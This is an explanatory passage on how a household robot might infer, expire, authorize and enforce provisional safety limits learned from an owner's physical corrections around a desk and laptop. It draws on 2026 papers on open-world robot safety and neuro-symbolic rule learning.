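The robot can still test a provisional limit as described earlier, by keeping its distance on a crowded desk and seeing whether the owner pushes the cup closer. If a push is 82% likely both from an owner with a preference and from one with no lasting wish, her leaving the arm alone raises the probability of a limit from 39% to 78%. If she does push the cup closer, the robot can replace the limit with a weight. If she isn't there to react, the robot has to ask her later to confirm the limit.

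The robot could also let an unconfirmed limit expire after enough crowded days on which a false limit would have got in her way. Counting those days makes more sense than setting a fixed date, because a quiet month on a clear desk isn't evidence against a limit. When the limit expires, the robot should keep a weight in its place. In the loss table, keeping only a weight when she had a limit has a loss of 20, whereas forgetting the push has a loss of 50. None of the experiments described here tested limits that expire.

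Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, would probably object to expiry. They argue that a restriction should stay in force until new evidence or an authorized person shows that it no longer applies, and that missing evidence is a reason to keep it. In their example, someone interrupts a robot while it is rinsing paint out of a cloth. The cloth is folded, so the robot can't see whether it is clean, and the robot shouldn't use the cloth on a pale chair just because its records list the cleaning as done. That seems right for the cloth, because the robot knows there was paint on it. The argument is much less convincing for a limit that the robot inferred from one push and that is probably false. A reasonable compromise would be to let guesses expire and keep confirmed limits until an authorized person lifts them.

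Physical corrections also raise the question of who has the authority to change a limit. Tsai and colleagues give the example of a homeowner who bars the robot from a room and a guest who asks it to fetch something from there. The guest's request doesn't change the homeowner's rule. Similarly, a guest who pushes the cup towards the laptop shouldn't be able to relax the owner's limit, but the robot can't tell from its joint torques who is pushing.

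They also propose attaching each restriction to the object it concerns. If the owner takes her laptop to the sofa, the limit should move with it, and the robot should be able to use the empty patch of desk again. This would also remove some bans that began with a passing event. If only her hand was under the robot's arm, the ban would end once she moved her hand away. If the laptop was there too, the robot would still have to decide whether she was protecting her hand or the laptop.

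Tsai and colleagues ran no experiments, but others have tested limits that depend on context. The safety filter that distinguishes a cup of water from a dry sponge worked on a real robot arm. Tsai and colleagues also cite 30 trials in which a four-legged robot inferred rules from camera images. The remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or misplacing the boundary, rather than from failing to enforce a correct one. In both systems, the rules came from what the robot saw or was told about the scene, not from people pushing it.

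False limits would be easier to remove if people could read them. *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes each rule as a combination of named conditions. A neural network estimates from an image how true each condition is, and the software multiplies the estimates. If "the object holds liquid" scores 0.9 and "the object is above the laptop" scores 0.8, the combination scores 0.72. For a dry sponge, the first score might be 0.05, which would lower the combined score to 0.04. When the scene breaks a rule, the system can show which one, so an owner whose robot refused to bring her coffee could see why and delete a limit she never meant to set.

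Ye and colleagues tested their system on images of real robot scenes. The system learns to recognize the conditions, but experts write the rules, because the researchers hold that such decisions "must always come from the responsible institution". In a home, that would presumably be the owner. A robot could draft a rule from her push and wait for her approval, but this would combine two methods that researchers have so far tested separately.

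Even a correct limit can do damage if the robot applies it too late. Tsai and colleagues describe an experiment in which an arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, tilting the water by 22.3 degrees and spilling it. When the controller took the movement of the liquid into account, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by only 5.3 degrees. At half a metre per second, a steady slowdown over 0.87 seconds covers about 22 centimetres. A robot that detects the limit only when the cup is 10 centimetres from the laptop will therefore either cross the edge or stop so sharply that it risks spilling coffee on the keyboard.
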